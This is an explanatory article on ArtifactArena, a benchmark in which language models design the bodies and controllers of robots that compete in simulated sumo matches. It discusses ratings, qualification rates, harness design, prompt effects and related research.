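# Robots designed by language models and tested in simulated contests: what such a benchmark measures

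## Background: simulated robots and the testing of language models

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to respond to text. Researchers compare such models by giving them the same tasks. In one recent kind of test, each model designs a robot by describing its body and writing the program that drives it. A simulator then pits the robot against robots designed by other models, and the organisers rank the models by their robots' wins and losses.

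The fullest published example is *ArtifactArena* (Tiwary, Mayo and colleagues, 2026), from a group based mainly at MIT. It had 21 models build robots that try to push each other off a raised circular platform 15 metres across. The robots compete without human steering or jury scoring. The version of 5 October 2026 includes models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several Chinese companies. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with a rating of 1539, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 1310 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 1223.

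### A robot made of text

A language model submits its robot as text. Part of the text describes the body, or morphology. In ArtifactArena this part uses a format called MJCF, in which one line might define a box and its material, while others attach a wheel to the box with a hinge and put a motor on the hinge. The simulator calculates each part's mass from its volume and the density of its material, so a plastic slab 1.2 metres square and 25 centimetres thick comes to about 342 kilograms. The rest of the text is the controller, a Python program. Every hundredth of a second of simulated time, it receives the positions, speeds and contacts of both robots and returns a number for each motor between −1 (full reverse) and 1 (full forward). A crude controller might turn towards the opponent, drive at it and brake near the edge. The researchers call the body and controller together an artifact.

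A robot's body and its controller depend on each other. A controller that brakes one metre from the edge may suit a slow robot but brake far too late for a fast one. *Debate2Create* (2025) uses language models to design a robot's body along with the reward for training it, because a body and a controller that fit each other can outperform any design found by holding one of them fixed. Designing both means searching a much larger space of possible designs.

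The language model takes no part in a match once it begins, which distinguishes this kind of test from others that look similar. Anthropic has run simulated control tasks in several forms. In one, which it calls direct control, the model chooses the forces or torques at every step. A model that writes a controller beforehand has to include code for events that might occur, such as the robot landing on its back.

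The simulator's core is a physics engine, software that computes how simulated bodies move and collide. It advances in very small time steps, starting each one with the position and velocity of every part. It adds up the forces on each part from gravity, the motors, joint resistance, and the pressure and friction wherever surfaces touch. From the forces and masses it computes each part's acceleration, then its new velocity and position, which the next step starts from. ArtifactArena uses the MuJoCo engine and runs 40 steps between controller calls, each lasting a quarter of a millisecond. In one step, a falling robot gains about 2.5 millimetres per second of speed. A match that reaches the five-minute limit takes 1.2 million steps. Contacts are the hard part of the calculation, and every engine approximates them.

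### Benchmarks, reliability and ratings

A benchmark tests every model on the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same scoring rule. Most benchmarks for language models are static, meaning that the questions and correct answers do not change. A robot contest is only partly static. Tiwary and colleagues keep the simulator and the rules fixed, but the set of opponents grows as new robots enter.

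The usefulness of a score depends on its reliability and its construct validity. Reliability is how far repeating a measurement gives the same result. A bathroom scale is reliable if someone steps on it three times in a minute and it reads 70 kilograms each time. Construct validity is how far a score measures the ability that people say it measures. The same reading would have poor construct validity as a measure of physical fitness, because an athlete and someone who never exercises can weigh the same. A robot contest is reliable if replaying the matches, or asking the same models for new robots, would give much the same ranking. Its construct validity is harder to establish, because the ranking might reflect engineering ability or something narrower, such as a knack for designing low, heavy wedges.

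Organisers usually report contest results on the Elo scale from chess, where only the differences between ratings matter. Robots with equal ratings should be evenly matched, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. GPT-6 Astra's 229-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 gives it odds of a little under four to one, or an expected score of about 79 from 100 matches if a draw counts as half a win. In ArtifactArena the average rating is always 1000, so a robot's rating reflects its standing among the robots it has met.

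### Contests between simulated bodies before language models

Contests between simulated bodies are much older than language models. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* shows the creatures Karl Sims bred in 1994, some to swim or walk and others to compete for a green cube. Each creature had a body of rigid blocks connected by joints and a small network of computing elements that drove the joints. A single set of simulated genes encoded both, so body and behaviour evolved together. In each contest, two creatures started on opposite sides of the cube. After eight seconds the closer one scored higher, and higher still if it had kept its rival away. Sims typically used populations of 300, kept the best fifth, and replaced the rest with altered or crossbred copies of the survivors. Some creatures evolved to crawl to the cube, others to shove the opponent aside. The overall winner swept the cube away with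 one arm and caught it with the other.

Sims ran into problems that any designer of such a contest still faces. A tall creature could do well by toppling onto the cube, so he made every creature start behind a slanted plane, which set tall bodies further back. He also kept a reel of outtakes in which creatures had found unexpected ways to cheat. If each creature met one random opponent, luck could matter more than ability, but testing every creature against every other took too much computing time. Sims mostly had each creature face the best one from the previous generation.

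Hobbyists meanwhile built physical robots to compete. In Japanese robot sumo, according to Digital Trends, a robot wins by pushing its opponent out of the ring. Some of the robots steer themselves and others have a human driver. Most look alike, with a ramp at the front, and the clever part is the software. *Dream, build, destroy, repeat* (Wilson, 2026) profiles an MIT student club that builds robots for more destructive combat and whose earlier machines appeared on the television show BattleBots. Tiwary and colleagues name that show as one of their inspirations.

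In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) staged sumo bouts in MuJoCo. They supplied the bodies, a four-legged "ant" with eight motorised joints and a humanoid with seventeen, and trained the controllers by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that earn reward. An agent gained 1,000 points for a win and lost 1,000 for a defeat, and both agents lost 1,000 for a draw. During the first 10 to 15 per cent of training the agents also earned points for basics such as staying upright, since a humanoid that cannot stand will never win by accident. The researchers rewarded no particular fighting move, yet humanoids learned to brace themselves and to butt with their heads. In one run an agent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring as its opponent charged. The researchers' explanation is that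 a capable opponent makes even a bare ring a demanding environment, and that an opponent of similar strength always provides about the right level of difficulty.

The experiments by Bansal and colleagues also give some early, mixed evidence on whether success in the ring carries over to other settings. Agents that trained for a long time against one opponent became good at beating it but coped poorly with others. Training in a pool of three policies helped the humanoids a good deal and the ants hardly at all. The researchers also tested whether an agent trained in sumo could stay standing in simulated gusts of wind, which it had never met. Under the weakest gusts it stayed up for an average of 372 out of a possible 500 time steps, against 179 for an agent that had only learned to walk. Under the strongest, the averages were 123 and 95. The sumo agent had therefore learned some balance that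 was useful elsewhere, though this is only one skill and is closely related to the one it had trained.

Bansal's agents had fixed bodies. *CompetEvo* (2024) let agents change their bodies as they practised, and they developed sturdier limbs that gave them a clear advantage over the original design. All of this work relied on search, in which a program tried an enormous number of variants and kept those that won. A language model can submit a working robot without having seen any simulated matches. It relies on whatever it learned about wedges and wheel grip in training, which is the reason for using the contest to test the model.

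### Why evaluators turned to contests

Evaluators of language models had their own reasons to move towards contests. A static benchmark is saturated when the leading models answer nearly every question correctly, so that it no longer separates them. Tiwary and colleagues count several of the best-known tests as saturated, including MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. In *ZeroSumEval*, a framework for playing models against each other in games, Alyahya, Khan and colleagues (2025) add the problem of contamination, in which test questions enter a model's training data and inflate its score. A contest ought to suffer less from both problems. It gets harder as the competing models improve, and it has no answer key to memorise, although a later model could still learn from winning designs that the organisers have published.

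In some contests, people choose the winner. On the platform that Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes, users ask for a website, compare the results from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Votes are slow to collect, and Alyahya and colleagues cite research showing that voters lean towards long and "pretty" answers. Using a language model as the judge is quicker, but such judges also tend to favour longer answers, and the order of the answers can affect their verdicts. The main attraction of using a physics simulation to decide the result is that a robot loses if it touches the floor below the platform, regardless of how well its designer wrote about it.

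Some competitions still need a judge, however. The seven games in *ZeroSumEval* include chess, where the rules determine the result, and debate, where a jury of language models awards the points. Alyahya and colleagues argue that rank matters more than a raw score because people mostly want to compare models with one another. A ranking helps someone choose between two models, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know whether any of them can design a machine that works, because the best robot ranks first even when the whole field is poor.

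As of early December 2026, ArtifactArena appears to be the only published benchmark in which language models design both the bodies and the controllers of robots that compete directly against each other. Related projects include only some of these elements. In *LLM Skirmish* (2026), models write code that plays one-on-one strategy games and can revise it between rounds, but they don't design bodies. *RoboMorph* (Qiu, Pałucki and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose bodies for different terrains, but reinforcement learning supplies the controllers and the robots face no opponents. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) has models control a ready-made simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks.

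Any discussion of the method therefore has to rely mostly on ArtifactArena, and has to consider whether a winning robot shows that the model behind it is more capable. A match establishes only which of two robots won. Judging the models from such results also means accounting for the number of attempts each model had, the feedback it received, the rules of the ring, the approximations in the physics engine, the opponents in the pool and the rating formula, any of which could favour one model over another. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, leads under two of the three design procedures that the researchers tried and comes third under the other. Tiwary and colleagues ask readers to treat the leaderboard as a measure of competitive design and control in simulation, and to draw no direct conclusions about robots in the real world.

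## What the model is asked to design

Every model in ArtifactArena receives the same long prompt, which begins with an instruction to design a robot that wins as many tournament matches as it can. The reply must contain six parts in a fixed order: a name for the robot, a strategy, a hardware plan with mass and size calculations, a controller plan, the body file and the Python program. Only the last two affect a match. The researchers keep the others as a record of what the model was trying to do.

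### Describing the body

MuJoCo's *XML Reference* explains that all information in an MJCF body file goes into elements, such as `body` or `joint`, and their attributes, such as `size` or `axis`. The invented fragment below describes the hull and left wheel of a plain two-wheeled robot.

```xml
<body name="hull" pos="0 0 0.2">
  <freejoint name="root"/>
  <geom name="slab" type="box" size="0.5 0.4 0.05" material="steel"/>
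  <body name="left_wheel" pos="0 0.5 0">
    <joint name="left_axle" type="hinge" axis="0 1 0"/>
    <geom name="left_tyre" type="cylinder" size="0.2 0.05"
          euler="1.5708 0 0" material="rubber"/>
  </body>
</body>
<motor name="left_drive" joint="left_axle" gear="500"/>
```

The first line opens a body called `hull`, centred 20 centimetres above the ground. The free joint on the next line lets the whole robot move and turn in any direction. A robot must have exactly one free joint, so no part can come off during a match. The first `geom` gives the hull its shape. MuJoCo measures a box from its centre to its faces, so these three numbers describe a slab 1 metre long, 80 centimetres wide and 10 centimetres thick, which in steel weighs 624 kilograms.

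The second `body` is the wheel, half a metre to the left of the hull's centre, and the hinge lets it spin about the sideways axis. Its `geom` is a rubber cylinder 10 centimetres thick with a radius of 20 centimetres. A cylinder stands on end by default, so the `euler` attribute tips it by 1.5708 radians, or 90 degrees. After the two closing tags, the last line attaches a motor to the hinge. Its `gear` of 500 means a torque of 500 newton metres at full command, which produces a driving force of 2,500 newtons where the tread meets the ground. A matching wheel and motor on the right would bring the robot to about 664 kilograms. In a complete file, the motors go in a separate block, and every part has a short description of its purpose, which the fragment omits.

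A small error in such a file can ruin a robot. MuJoCo reads angles in degrees by default, but ArtifactArena sets the unit to radians. A model that wrote 90 for a right angle would rotate the wheel more than 14 full turns and leave it about 27 degrees off its intended angle, so it would wobble on its axle. Tiwary and colleagues state the unit in the prompt, along with a long guide to the format.

Each shape takes one of eight materials, which fixes its density and its grip.

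| Material | Density (kg/m³) | Friction coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Foam | 200 | 0.50 |
| Plastic | 950 | 0.25 |
| Rubber | 1,200 | 1.60 |
| Carbon fibre | 1,700 | 0.35 |
| Aluminium | 2,700 | 0.45 |
| Titanium | 4,500 | 0.40 |
| Steel | 7,800 | 0.60 |
| Tungsten | 19,300 | 0.40 |

The friction coefficient is the largest sideways force a contact can withstand before slipping, divided by the force pressing the surfaces together. A robot's grip on the platform depends only on the robot's own material, not on the platform's friction. A 500-kilogram robot resting on rubber can push with up to about 7,850 newtons before it slips, compared with about 1,230 on plastic. Since the heaviest material grips poorly, a designer who wants both weight and traction has to get them from different parts.

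The robot must weigh between 25 and 800 kilograms. A tungsten cube weighing 800 kilograms would be only 35 centimetres across, while the same weight of foam would fill four cubic metres. The robot must also fit in a box 2.44 metres long, 2.44 metres wide and 3.05 metres high from the start of the match to the end, so a robot whose lifting arm swings outside the box loses immediately.

Each motor adds 0.01 kilograms for every newton of force or newton metre of torque, so the motor in the fragment weighs 5 kilograms. Motors have no limit on speed or power. Springs can have any stiffness but must start relaxed, so a robot cannot start a contest with energy already stored. The simulator ignores any mass or density that a model writes into the file, and it removes settings that would cancel gravity or change how surfaces collide. A robot may have up to 2,000 bodies, 2,000 shapes and 2,000 motors,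 far more than the largest numbers in the researchers' big sampling run, which were 15, 58 and 14.

### Writing the controller

A crude controller for the same invented robot needs only seven lines.

```python
import math
def policy_step(obs):
    dx, dy, dz = obs["opponent_pos"] - obs["my_pos"]
    error = math.atan2(dy, dx) - obs["my_yaw"]
    turn = 0.5 * math.sin(error)
    drive = 0.5 if obs["my_edge_distance"] > 1.5 else -0.5
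    return {"left_drive": drive - turn, "right_drive": drive + turn}
```

The first line loads Python's mathematics library, one of five libraries that a controller may use. The second names the function that the simulator calls, and `obs` holds the current state of the match. The third calculates the opponent's distance along each axis. The fourth converts these distances into a direction and subtracts the robot's own heading to get the angle it has to turn. The fifth converts the angle into a steering signal, which is positive when the opponent is on the left. The sixth sets half power forwards, or half power in reverse if the robot's centre of mass is within 1.5 metres of the edge. The last line returns a command for each motor, with more power to the right wheel when the robot needs to turn left.

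This controller has a serious fault. If an opponent pushes the robot backwards until it is a metre from the edge, still facing the centre, the sixth line makes it reverse off the platform. The researchers warn models about this kind of mistake and suggest checking, for example, whether a robot that starts facing away from its opponent would turn round or drive off the edge.

The fragment reads four of more than 50 fields. Others give the time remaining and how close each robot is to losing for inactivity. The controller also receives a full description of the opponent, including its shapes, masses, joints and motor strengths, without the error of a real sensor. GPT-6 Astra used this description in a controller that treats any opposing hinge motor stronger than 1,800 newton metres as a possible weapon and chooses its approach accordingly.

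A controller can store information during a match, but the simulator clears its memory before the next one, so it cannot learn about an opponent from one match to the next. The controller also has no access to files or the network. The example controllers given by Tiwary and colleagues range from 71 lines of code, written by Grok 4.20, to 1,700, written by GPT-5.4.

### Static checks and trial matches

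Before it can fight, a robot must pass a set of static checks. MuJoCo must be able to compile the body file, and the body must have a single free joint, a name for every shape and motor, and a mass and size within the limits. The checking program also calls the controller once with a real observation to catch errors in the code and commands for motors that do not exist. A robot that fails any check forfeits the tournament.

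The robot then has three 20-second trial matches against a plastic slab of about 342 kilograms, which has no motors but can slide or topple. The robot loses a match if its centre of mass has moved less than half a metre over the previous ten seconds, but this inactivity rule does not apply to the slab. The paper defines passing as not losing the best of three matches. The prompt is worded more loosely, and a model could take it to mean that losing a single match means failing.

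Either way, draws are enough to qualify, so a robot that drove in circles for 20 seconds and never touched the slab would pass. Passing shows that the robot can move under its own power, stay on the platform and keep within the size limit.

### How often models succeed

To see how often models can do this without feedback, Tiwary and colleagues asked each of the 21 models for 250 robots. Of the 5,250 attempts, 4,384 produced robots that the simulator could build, and 2,242 of those qualified. That is 43 per cent of all attempts, but the rate varied enormously between models.

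| Model | Share of attempts that qualified |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 2% |

A model with a 2 per cent rate got about five working robots out of 250. These rates measure how reliably a model produces a working robot, not how good its best robot is. Claude Fable 5 qualified most often but finished outside the top three on the leaderboard, behind its successor. A middling rate matters little if a model can make several attempts and enter the best one. Ten independent attempts have a 94 per cent chance of including at least one qualifier at GPT-5.6 Luna's rate of 24 per cent, but only an 18 per cent chance at a rate of 2 per cent, so the weakest models would usually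 have nothing to enter.

The models also had different limits on the length of a reply, and exceeding the limit ended the attempt. Grok 4.20 had 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), Google's models about 65,000, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's models 128,000. A tight limit could hurt a model that reasons at length before it writes code. But the limits cannot fully explain the results at the bottom of the table, because Grok 4.5 had 131,072 tokens and did no better than Grok 4.20.

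The researchers examined why robots failed in a smaller sample. Of the 216 that were built successfully but did not qualify, 125 drove off the platform, 60 broke the inactivity rule and 29 exceeded the size limit while moving. The slab cannot push, so none of the 125 was forced off. Many of them presumably had controllers with faults like the one in the invented example.

### Sound ideas that fail on a technicality

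Some failures are weak evidence about a model's grasp of mechanics. GPT-6 Astra designed a robot called Omnidirectional Traction Thief, which rolls on spheres that stick out above and below its chassis so that it can keep driving if it is overturned. It lost all three trials because it extended beyond the size box as it moved. One of Claude Fable 5.1's designs lost two of three trials for a similar reason, when its lifting arm rose. After seeing the result, the model moved the wheels and the ramp, and the revised robot won all three trials, so the lifting idea had been workable from the start.

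Kimi K3's first five versions of a heavy wedge won only two of 15 trial rounds, because the four wheels dragged sideways in turns and the motors could not overcome the resistance. The sixth version drove two wheels under the centre of mass and won all three of its rounds. A model that understood the mechanics would have avoided this problem, so here the trials tested what they were meant to test.

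The published figures allow a rough estimate of how common each kind of failure is. In the large run, 866 attempts produced no robot that would build, and 2,142 produced one that failed to qualify. If size violations were as common among these 2,142 as in the smaller sample, they would account for about 290. Together with the 866, this suggests that the format and the size rule caused at most two-fifths of all failures. Most of the rest came from robots that drove off the edge or barely moved. Some of the two-fifths also reflect engineering ability, since engineers have to work within size limits.

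*MobileCopilot* (Watanabe, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how much the file format matters. Three models designed wheeled robots from the same 50 requests in two formats. The first was the usual set of separate files for ROS and Gazebo, a widely used robot software system and simulator. The second was a compact new language, with a compiler that fits the parts together and works out the control settings. With the new language, the share of robots that completed their programmed behaviour in simulation rose from 24 to 74 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 40 to 82 for GPT-6 Astra and from 22 to 64 for Claude Opus 4.8.

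The models stayed in the same order, but GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 16 points to 8, while GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 grew from 2 points to 10. Each model tried each task only once per format, so a 2-point difference represents one robot.

The compiler does some of the engineering, so notation alone cannot explain the jump. In a second test, Watanabe and colleagues fixed the list of parts and asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 for only the robot's description and control settings, in one reply. In every language, between 88 and 96 per cent of the robots then moved on command. The lowest figure was for Claude Opus 4.8 using the new language, where it broke the rules for naming wheels in four of 50 cases. Similarly, in ArtifactArena, a controller that misspells a motor's name fails before the first match.

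A valid file also doesn't guarantee a working robot. In *Bridging Language and Physics*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write MuJoCo files for flexible robots that bend when tendons pull on them. The model almost never produced a valid and stable file when it was given only the task and its surroundings. When the researchers added MuJoCo's specification, code examples and up to eight rounds of feedback, 96.2 per cent of designs were valid. Only 26.7 per cent could do their task, even with a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

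Models can also rank differently on the two measures. On a test of crawling over flat ground, 73 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's designs were valid, against 67 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but none of the Gemini robots succeeded, while 27 per cent of the Claude robots did. With 15 designs per model, the gap in validity is one robot and the gap in success is four.

A benchmark could depend less on a model's ability to write the file format. In *RobotDesignGPT* (2026), for instance, GPT-4o builds an MJCF robot step by step through a software library instead of writing the whole file at once. ArtifactArena's organisers could also report each model's failures separately for the static checks, the size rule and the driving trials. Readers could then tell whether a model with a rate of 4 per cent mostly writes broken files or mostly builds robots that fall off the edge.

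### How the prompt steers the design

Tiwary and colleagues call their prompt "descriptive rather than prescriptive". They explain the rules and the simulator at length so that models do not have to make assumptions, and tell models that the rules "do not prescribe what robot to build". There is a good case for this detail, because a model that had to guess the unit of angle or the friction of rubber might fail for reasons unrelated to design. GPT-5's near-total failure without MuJoCo's specification suggests that such failures could be common.

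At the end of the prompt, under the heading "performance-first design mandate", the researchers tell models to take calculated risks and to prefer a bold design to a generic one. They count a reliable robot as a failure if it draws or loses against stronger ones. They also urge models to "seriously consider" custom surfaces, which a model defines as a mesh of triangles, and to use simple boxes and cylinders only where these are the best choice. These instructions push every model towards a particular style of engineering rather than describing the rules or the simulator.

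The prompt's wording makes some of the results less surprising. Of the robots in the large run, 29 per cent included a custom mesh, which the researchers present as a surprising use of the full design space, but the prompt contained several sentences recommending custom meshes. The researchers were also surprised that 96 controllers written without any feedback could detect that the robot was upside down and adjust its driving. This is still impressive, but the prompt included instructions to plan for tipping and for recovering from bad situations. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5 only a brief description of each task, with no hints about mechanical layout, and found most of its robots relatively simple. We would expect this difference if the prompt's encouragement had an effect, but the tasks and models differ too much to establish that it did.

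The mandate for boldness may also lower qualification rates. Custom surfaces are harder to get right, and the researchers warn that MuJoCo can treat empty space near sharp edges as solid. A model that follows the mandate closely could qualify less often than one that builds a safe box on wheels. Giving every model the same text does not remove this problem, because models differ in how literally they take instructions. The seven-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 could come from a difference in skill or in how risky their designs are.

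Tiwary and colleagues do not report a comparison of prompts, although it would be simple to run. They could give the same models the current prompt, a version without the closing mandate, and a version that asks for a dependable robot. If the share of custom meshes fell sharply without the mandate, the prompt would be largely responsible for them. If qualification rates rose when the prompt asked for a dependable robot, some of the current failures would have resulted from risks that the researchers had asked the models to take.

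The models might all change their designs in response to a new prompt and still finish in the same order on the leaderboard, much as they did when Watanabe and colleagues changed the format. To test this, the organisers would need several runs with each prompt. If the order changed more between prompts than between runs of the same prompt, a rating would describe how well a model works with one particular set of instructions. The samples would also have to be large, because a qualification rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points with 30 robots per model and about 6 with 250.

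## How the design is produced: separate attempts, revision and open-ended work

How well a model's robot fights depends partly on the harness, the procedure the organisers set up around the model. The harness sets how many attempts the model gets, what it learns from them and which tools it can use. Tiwary and colleagues tried three harnesses with every model. Each harness allowed ten calls (a call is one request to the model and its reply), and they ran each one three times per model.

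### Three ways to spend ten calls

In the simplest harness, the model makes ten separate attempts. It receives the same prompt each time and designs one robot per attempt, without feedback on how any of them performed. The robots that qualify play each other in a round robin, and the winner becomes the entry from that run.

In the revision harness, the ten calls run one after another. After each call, the harness checks the new robot and runs its trial matches against the plastic slab. The next call includes the results, the state of the match at every time step, a log of what the model changed in each version, and the best robot so far. At the end, all the valid versions play a round robin. The winner is not always the last version. In one of GPT-6 Astra's runs, it was the sixth of ten.

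The third harness, the Design Lab, is open-ended. The model works in a sealed-off folder that contains the simulator's source code, and it has 18 tools for reading and writing files, running programs, staging matches, analysing recordings and saving robots. A single call can request many tool uses, which the harness carries out in order, returning all the results with the next call. On each call, the model sees its current draft, a one-line record of each past step, the latest results and any notes it wrote for itself, but not the whole earlier conversation. After the last call, the saved robots play a round robin, and unsaved drafts do not count.

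No model sees a rival's robot in any of these harnesses. The slab is the only opponent supplied, but in the workshop a model can build others. Claude Fable 5.1 saved its first design as a practice opponent and then wrote two robots to attack it. One was a top-heavy rammer with an upright bumper, and the other was a copy of its own wedge, lowered by two millimetres so the lip touched the platform.

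### How revision rescued a wedge

The wedge robot designed by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows what feedback can add. Its first five versions won only two of 15 trial rounds. The plan from the start was to get the wedge under the opponent and shove. Those five versions steered like a tank, by running the wheels on one side faster than those on the other. Such a robot can turn only if its wheels slide sideways, so the grip that helps it push also resists every turn.

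In an invented example, an 800-kilogram robot stands on four rubber wheels, each half a metre in front of or behind its centre. Rubber's friction coefficient of 1.6 allows a total sideways drag of about 12,600 newtons. Acting half a metre from the centre, this drag resists turning with a torque of up to 6,300 newton metres. The two 500-newton-metre motors in the earlier two-wheeled example would supply only 2,500 newton metres of turning torque.

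After Kimi K3 diagnosed the fault, it moved the drive weight to two wheels at the centre of mass, where drag has almost no leverage against a turn. The new version, named Fulcrum, could pivot on the spot, though the plan had not changed since the first version.

With separate attempts, Kimi K3 might have produced this layout by chance, but it would have received no feedback showing that its earlier robots could not turn. With five calls instead of ten, the run would have ended before the repair. Still, three wins against a passive slab are weak evidence of how Fulcrum would perform against a robot that pushes back.

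Most models kept their first strategy and used feedback to fix its faults. For example, when the match record showed Claude Fable 5's robot overrunning the edge, the model replaced a fixed stopping distance with a speed limit based on braking distance. Separate attempts produced a median of 19 structurally distinct designs, compared with 12 under revision.

Some revisions did more than repair faults. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 began with a robot that could attack only from the front. The fourth version added a second ramp and a swinging 320-kilogram tungsten weight, and the ninth version won the run's round robin with 38 wins and 16 losses.

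Revision also made the weaker models more dependable. Within ten revisions, 19 of the 21 models reached a qualifying design in every run. Three models had qualified in 4 per cent of attempts or fewer in the large test without feedback, so at least one of them reached a qualifying design in every run when it could revise. A benchmark using only separate attempts would have made such a model look almost unable to design a qualifying robot.

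### One model, several ratings

Revision produced the best robot for 15 of the 21 models, including the three at the top of the leaderboard. Separate attempts worked best for GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the workshop worked best for Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3. None of the seven highest-rated robots came from the workshop, and three models produced no usable entry there.

GPT-6 Astra's best revised robot has a rating of 1539, and its best robot from separate attempts has 1352. With a 187-point advantage, the revised robot should score about 75 out of 100 against the one from separate attempts. Changing the harness therefore made a difference about four-fifths as large as GPT-6 Astra's 229-point lead over the next model, Claude Fable 5.1.

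Feedback helps some models more than others, so the choice of harness affects their ranking. Among robots from the workshop alone, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 rank above GPT-6 Astra, so a benchmark that used only that harness would have had a different winner. GPT-6 Astra's rating of 1539 applies only to the model working with match feedback and ten revisions.

The main leaderboard shows each model's best result from the three harnesses. This is a reasonable way to estimate what a model can do in favourable conditions, but it compares revised robots from some models with unrevised robots from others.

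GPT-6 Astra would rank first even without revision, though most of its lead comes from revision. Its robot from separate attempts is rated 42 points above Claude Fable 5.1's revised robot, for an expected score of 56 out of 100 against it. With only three runs per harness, a lead this small could easily disappear in a repeat.

The workshop's poor results are more surprising, since a model can learn everything there that it could from revision, and much more. This may be partly due to how the models used their calls. Under revision, every call is a request for a complete robot. In the workshop, models use some calls to read code or write tests, which leaves fewer robots to choose from at the end. In the published example, Claude Fable 5.1 alternated between building and testing.

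Tiwary and colleagues observe that open-ended work can also fail when the model's own tests differ from the real tournament. A robot developed to beat the model's other designs may do poorly against a rival built on a different principle. The model's limited memory between calls may add to the problem.

Ten calls is also few for open-ended engineering, and the researchers limit their conclusion to tests of that length. A longer test might favour the workshop and might also favour different models.

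### Equal calls, unequal budgets

Tiwary and colleagues describe the three harnesses as matched in computing effort, measured by the number of calls, but a call accomplishes very different things in each.

| | Separate attempts | Revision | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per run | 10 | 10 | Up to 10 |
| Complete robots requested | 10 | 10 | No fixed number |
| Trial matches the model learns from | None | 3 per version | No fixed number |
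| Can the model write its own tests? | No | No | Yes |

Tool use in the workshop does not count towards the budget. A model can run Python programs that import the simulator, so it could in principle test hundreds of wheel positions in a single call. The workshop's low ratings are therefore not due to a smaller simulation allowance. If anything, the workshop offered more resources than the call count suggests.

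The token budgets also differ between models, because Tiwary and colleagues allowed each model the longest reply that its provider documents. This limit ranges from 32,000 tokens for Grok 4.20 to 1,048,576 for Kimi K3, so over ten calls Grok 4.20 could write at most 320,000 tokens and Kimi K3 more than ten million. Even the lowest limit does not affect a model whose replies never exceed 30,000 tokens.

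Each call also has a time limit of 100 minutes. To use its full token allowance in that time, Kimi K3 would have to produce about 175 tokens a second. Some models may therefore be limited by the speed of the provider's computers, which is unrelated to skill in designing robots, rather than by the token allowance.

Matching tokens instead of calls would not ensure equal spending, because a token from one model can cost many times as much as a token from another. Someone choosing a model for paid design work might want budgets matched in money, whereas someone studying the limits of a model's ability might want to give it as many tokens as it can use. The organisers could help both by publishing each entry's tokens, cost and simulated matches alongside its rating. They could also repeat the test with different numbers of calls, such as five, 20 and 40. If the models ranked in the same order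 each time, the choice of ten calls would matter much less.

### When any harness is welcome

Tiwary and colleagues call their arena "harness agnostic". They accept robots designed by a model alone or by people and models together, and they invite others to build better harnesses. This policy is sensible if the goal is to find the strongest possible robot, because it allows methods that the organisers did not think of.

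The policy makes the public leaderboard a poor measure of the models' own ability. An outside team could call an average model a thousand times, edit its robot by hand and overtake a better model that was called only ten times. The project's website provides a robot editor with a live simulated preview and lets people test designs against any released robot under tournament rules. Outside teams can therefore tune a design against robots it will later meet, which the 21 models in the main comparison could not do.

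The researchers avoided this problem in their comparison by running every model through the same three harnesses. To keep later comparisons fair, someone would have to run all the models through each new harness. Otherwise a company could tailor a harness to its own model and present the resulting rating as evidence about the model.

Tiwary and colleagues suggest that elaborate harnesses may matter less as models come to understand simulated physics better. GPT-6 Astra's rating of 1352 without feedback gives this some support, because no other model reached that rating with any harness. But Astra gained 187 points from revision, so even the strongest designer in the test benefited considerably from seeing what went wrong.

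### How much is the model and how much is search

A procedure that tries many designs and keeps the best will make progress even if it varies them at random, as happened with the evolved creatures of the 1990s. A good robot could therefore be due more to the search than to the language model. To separate the two effects, researchers need controls, such as the same search without a language model or the same model without feedback.

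Four studies of robot design offer some of these controls. Qiu and colleagues built a system in which a model assembles robots from standard parts. *LASeR* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had a model design soft robots on a grid of 25 cells, each rigid, soft, empty or a kind of muscle. *RoboMoRe* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) and *Debate2Create* had models adjust the dimensions of standard simulated bodies and write the reward used to train them.

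| Study | Language model and release | Designs tested per run | Main comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 125, then refinement | Random designs, human designs, conventional search |
| Qiu and colleagues | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 1,600 | An earlier search program |
| Song and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | 1,000 | Other search methods with equal budgets |
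| *Debate2Create* | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 80 | 80 designs from the same model without feedback |

Reinforcement learning produced the controllers in all four studies, so the studies test less of the design task than ArtifactArena does. Their models are also all older than ArtifactArena's leading models, three of them by at least two years. The studies are more useful for their experimental controls than for measuring what current models can do.

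#### What the model knows

The clearest evidence of design knowledge comes from small edits. When a new soft robot was too similar to an earlier one, Song and colleagues had GPT-4o mini change a few cells, 2.6 on average. These edits neither improved nor reduced performance significantly, whereas changing about as many cells at random reduced it significantly. The model evidently had some ability to identify cells that could be changed without harming performance.

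The same model could also apply lessons from one task to another. After seeing good robots for walking on flat ground, it proposed designs for crossing a soft rope bridge. Ten of these designs performed better on average than both random robots and the flat-ground robots it had seen. The model had no test results from the bridge, so it could not have found these designs by trial and error on that task.

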